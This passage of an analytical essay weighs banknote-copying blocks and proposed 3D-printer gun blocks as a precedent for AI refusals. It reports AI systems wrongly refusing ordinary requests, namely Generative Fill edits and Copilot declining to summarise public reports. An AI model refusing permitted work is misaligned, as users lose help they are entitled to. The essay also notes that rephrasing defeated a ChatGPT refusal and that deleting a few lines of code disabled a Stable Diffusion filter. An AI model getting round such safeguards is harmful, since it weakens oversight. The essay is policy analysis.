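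Connor seems to have been right about the CDS itself, since there is no sign that Adobe or the central banks extended it to other kinds of picture. But Adobe could speak only for its own software, and people with access to the underlying technology had already considered other uses. In 1994 the CIA asked Xerox whether the method that made copiers refuse to copy money could also protect classified documents. Peter Crean, a Xerox researcher, discussed ideas with two agents but told Quartz that he never learned whether the agency used the ideas. According to the minutes of the 1998 Stockholm meeting, circulated by the Bank for International Settlements (1998), Digimarc's marks might also be used to interfere with internet searches.

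The circles have spread further because anyone who knows the pattern can print it without approval from a copier manufacturer or a central bank. In December 2025, people affected by a 2023 security incident at Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, an American health insurer, received settlement cheques with several EURion constellations on them. The pattern may make the cheques harder to forge, but it may also stop recipients from making colour copies for their own records.

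In 2024 the British blogger Eden put the circles in the background of a web page, *You can't photocopy this blogpost (abusing EURion in CSS)*, as an experiment, and invited readers to print the page in colour and then try to photocopy it. One reader's Epson machine printed and copied it, perhaps because the circles came out at the wrong size. Another reader pasted a screenshot into Photoshop Elements, a simpler version of Photoshop, and got no warning, as one would expect from a detector that ignores the circles. That reader had seen the banknote warning earlier the same week while editing photographs of the new King Charles III notes.

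## Is this a sound precedent for refusals built into AI systems?

The banknote case is a good precedent for AI refusals that target something narrow and easy to recognise, but a weak one for broader refusals, because those depend on judging what a request means and what the user wants.

Few writers on AI cite the case. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, looked for lessons in other technologies that people can use for good or harm, including chemicals, biology, cryptography and nuclear technology, but did not discuss copiers. The comparison comes up more often in arguments about whether 3D printers should refuse to make gun parts. Those arguments are relevant to AI because a 3D printer, like a chatbot, can produce an almost unlimited range of things, and nobody marks the dangerous ones as banknotes are marked.

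### From copiers to 3D printers

As early as 2011, the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo wondered whether 3D printers might get blocks like those in copiers, and predicted that someone would try it and fail. Apart from money and perhaps fake diplomas, little that a person can print on paper is really harmful. 3D-printed objects are endlessly varied, and many of the dangerous ones also have good uses.

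*Blocking the Blueprint* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2024) makes a detailed case for trying a similar approach with 3D-printed guns. A 3D print starts as a computer model, which a program called a slicer divides into layers and turns into instructions for the printer. The paper suggests that slicers could recognise known gun designs, as the CDS recognises banknotes in Photoshop, and that the printer's own software could do the same, as copiers do with the EURion circles. But one study found more than 2,100 plans for printable guns from 2021 to 2023 alone, and many designs are slight variations on earlier ones. Veilleux-Lepage also concedes that putting a mark in the files is unlikely to work, so the software would have to recognise gun parts by their shape.

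Recognising a gun part in a 3D-printing file is much harder than finding five circles. Weinberg (2026), who oversaw trust and safety at a large 3D-printing service, says that even expensive engineering software cannot determine whether a spring belongs to a door, a shock absorber or a catapult. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, gives the example of a model of a hand drill, which looks rather like a weapon. A printer could instead compare each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with those of known gun files. But a trivial change to the file produces a different hash, even if the gun works just as well.

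Weinberg also thinks that banknote blocks work, to the extent that they do, because fairly few companies make paper printers and those companies discourage customers from modifying them. Most 3D printers run open-source software, so one update could remove a block. EFF expects many manufacturers to respond by locking each printer to a single approved slicer, which would inconvenience every owner.

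All3DP, a 3D-printing magazine, argues that currency detection "was never aimed at criminals", apparently meaning serious criminals. Central banks did mainly want to stop casual copiers, and supporters of blocking the printing of gun parts have a similar group in mind. Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored California's bill, mentioned teenagers tempted to print a weapon in their bedrooms. A block that a determined gunmaker could evade might still stop some of these teenagers.

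Two states have now passed laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to PoliticsNY's *Hochul signs bills aimed at improving public safety* (2026). The law, published by Public.Law as *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, requires a group of experts to recommend standards within a year of first meeting. It also allows the state to build a library of gun files for developing detectors. If the experts decide that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state need not write any rules until they decide that it is. Otherwise, the rules would take effect around mid-2029, based on the timetable in Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility*.

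California's law is more tentative. The June version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), would have banned the sale of most printers without a block, starting in December 2029. It would also have made it a crime to disable the block to make guns. The version that became law on 26 September depends on ASTM International, a standards body, publishing a standard first. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the state's justice department must start checking for one by July 2027 and can stop checking if none exists by July 2029.

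In Washington State, a bill to require blocks in 3D printers died in March 2026, as BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026) records. The legislature passed a separate bill that applies based on the user's intent and barely affects ordinary printing, according to Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*. Some prosecutors are trying the central banks' method of asking manufacturers directly. Prosecutors Against Gun Violence's *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies* (2026) urges them to put blocks in every 3D printer sold in the country.

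Nobody knows yet whether the blocks will work. *‘It’s not going to work’* (Lieb, 2026) quotes an employee of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, as saying the technology was ready. The head of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both states' legislation, called it "more of a political statement than anything else". *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026) warns that other states may copy New York before its rules take effect.

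### Two refusals in one program

Developers build refusals into AI systems partly through training. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) explains that they show a model examples of requests with ideal replies. People or other models then pick the better of two replies to the same request, and the model being trained learns to favour the kind they pick. If they pick refusals for dangerous requests, the model learns to refuse such requests. This training does not produce a separate detector that an engineer could take out and test.

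Developers can also put filters around the model. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes filters that check a request for sensitive words, and classifiers that check whether the output belongs to a forbidden category. A classifier is more like the CDS because it also typically compares a score with a limit that its designer sets. Anderljung and Hazell found the filters of the time fairly imprecise. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 would not draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

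Photoshop now refuses some AI edits as well as images of banknotes. In May 2023 Adobe was testing Generative Fill, a feature that adds AI-generated material to a picture. A user tried it on an image of a woman in a bunny outfit. It completed one of the ears but would not extend the stockinged legs, and displayed a warning about user guidelines. The user's complaint on Adobe's forum, *Generated images violate user guidelines* (2023), drew 1,389 replies. Other people reported refusals involving tree branches, a dado rail and the side of an elephant. One said the program rejected every German term they tried, including the word for water.

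In July a contributor complained that Adobe had made a policy decision to start controlling its users. This reminded another of the banknote block, and of teaching courses in banks where the graphic designers "went berserk". A third replied that the central banks had wanted that block, and quoted Adobe's statement about the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS). The correction was fair, though Adobe had still chosen to include the module. Adobe set the guidelines for Generative Fill itself.

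Adobe updated the service on 7 November 2023, five and a half months after the thread began. It told users to expect fewer errors "on or near skin-tone areas", which suggests that the filter had been mistaking harmless pictures for nudity. Adobe had been stricter with the CDS, rejecting early versions because they blocked too many innocent images. It released Generative Fill to the public with its mistakes, though as a test version, and asked users to report them.

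### Where the comparison holds

The biggest difference is that a banknote carries a signal its issuer put there for machines to read, while a request for help with fraud carries no such signal. A friendly email to a named accountant might be a sales pitch or an attempt to steal a password, and the text alone may not show which. EFF makes the same point about guns, arguing that copiers block one fixed design, while a ban on objects defined by their function needs a list that keeps growing.

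Some safeguards on digital content resemble banknote detection. Anderljung and Hazell mention that social media platforms use hash matching to find known child sexual abuse images. The target is specific, and hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to share it. The precedent fits such cases well, but it is a much weaker guide to classifiers that have to recognise harmful material nobody has seen before.

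Photoshop's banknote detector also treats all users alike. It blocked Jason Sheldon, the designer with written permission from the Bank of England, just as it would have blocked a forger. An AI system can consider the context, so it could help someone who explains that they are making a film prop. But it usually can't check the explanation, and rewording the request may change the answer. El Touny describes a user who asked ChatGPT about a technical control in the US government's AI Action Plan. The model refused, citing safety, then answered when the user rephrased the question.

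Central banks have clear authority over their own notes, and few people defend forgery, whereas AI developers often set their own rules on subjects where people disagree. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that "misuse" is a contentious and political idea, and stick to fairly clear cases. El Touny's main example is much less clear. Microsoft's Copilot refused to summarise a publicly available report and magazine article about the use of AI in the Gaza war, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the material. El Touny suspects that companies refuse such requests to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. That is plausible, but a few tests by one person can't establish Microsoft's reasons.

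El Touny at first got only a mention of "blocked content" from Copilot, and got a fuller reason after pressing it. Photoshop's banknote message was more helpful because it at least named the problem. Unlike the first buyers of Photoshop CS, AI users generally know that the product refuses some requests, but they may not know why it refused theirs. One contributor to the Generative Fill thread wanted a list of usable words, or any guidelines at all, to save time.

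Central banks offered lawful users approved images, but an AI developer can vet the person instead. Anderljung and Hazell suggest identity checks to keep out likely abusers, and similar checks could give verified researchers fuller access than the public. Vetting is more flexible than supplying stock images of banknotes, but people have to hand over personal information, and those without a recognised employer may find it harder to qualify. Likewise, the June version of California's bill exempted printers made and sold only for certain industries, such as aerospace and biomedicine, which would not have helped someone designing parts at home.

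People can evade both kinds of refusal. If Photoshop refused to open an image of a banknote, a user could try GIMP, though the printer might still refuse to print it. If one chatbot refuses a request, a user can try another, or use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code. A model that stays on its developer's servers is more like the paper printers Weinberg describes, because users cannot access its internal workings.

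Some harms also have a later barrier, as counterfeiting did with the printer. Knowing how to make a toxin is of limited use without the ingredients, and chemical weapons controls focus heavily on those. A fraudulent email needs no ingredients, so preventing it may depend more on the AI system's refusal.

### What a small error rate means

An AI system that receives a million harmless requests would wrongly refuse about one of them if its error rate were one in a million, but about 1,000 if the rate were 0.1%, which still sounds low.

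The difference grows when an AI agent works through a job with many steps. If a job has 100 harmless steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly refused, the chance that at least one is wrongly refused is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If the chance per step is one in a million, the total is about 0.01%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a system that refuses one step in a biology project may well refuse the next, but an error rate that is tolerable in conversation can still be a nuisance in longer work.

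Those rates are invented, but Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reported in January 2025 that a set of filters, tested mainly against questions about chemical weapons, raised the measured refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million requests. Some of those refusals may have been justified, and newer filters may do better. There is no comparable published figure for the CDS.

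An average error rate also doesn't show which users the mistakes affect. Generative Fill's errors seem to have especially affected people editing pictures of other people, so a portrait photographer might have run into them all day while someone editing landscapes saw few. The June version of California's bill would have required standards for acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives, but would not have required a detector to catch every gun. Photoshop never had a public limit of that kind for either of its refusals.

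### How far the precedent goes

Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting an AI system's capabilities is justified when other measures are not enough, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene. Banknote refusals are very well targeted but meet the other two conditions less well, because better notes and alert cashiers already stop many fakes and the loss to society is small. The case for refusing to help someone design a toxin is nearly the reverse, since the potential harm is enormous but dangerous questions are hard to tell from ordinary chemistry questions.

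A defender of AI refusals can argue from this contrast that if such a modest harm was reason enough to build a refusal into Photoshop, the risk of a mass poisoning should justify one too, even if it makes more mistakes. The argument has some force. The banknote case also shows that a refusal in a general-purpose tool can last for more than twenty years without spreading to other subjects, and that an imperfect barrier may be worth having if it barely inconveniences honest users.

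Most Photoshop users never encountered the banknote block, so they had little reason to mind it. That is the hardest part of the precedent to reproduce in AI refusals. The case also doesn't offer good evidence that refusals prevent much harm. A developer whose model refuses chemistry questions needs separate evidence that the answers would really help an attacker who could not easily get them elsewhere.

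The CDS also had a limit that AI systems lack, because its detector could block another kind of picture only if someone first put the watermark in it. EFF worries that print blocking could spread from guns to Pikachu toys and John Deere replacement parts, since the system would only need new database entries. An AI developer can similarly widen a refusal by retraining the model or adjusting a filter, and users may find out only when a request that used to work is refused.
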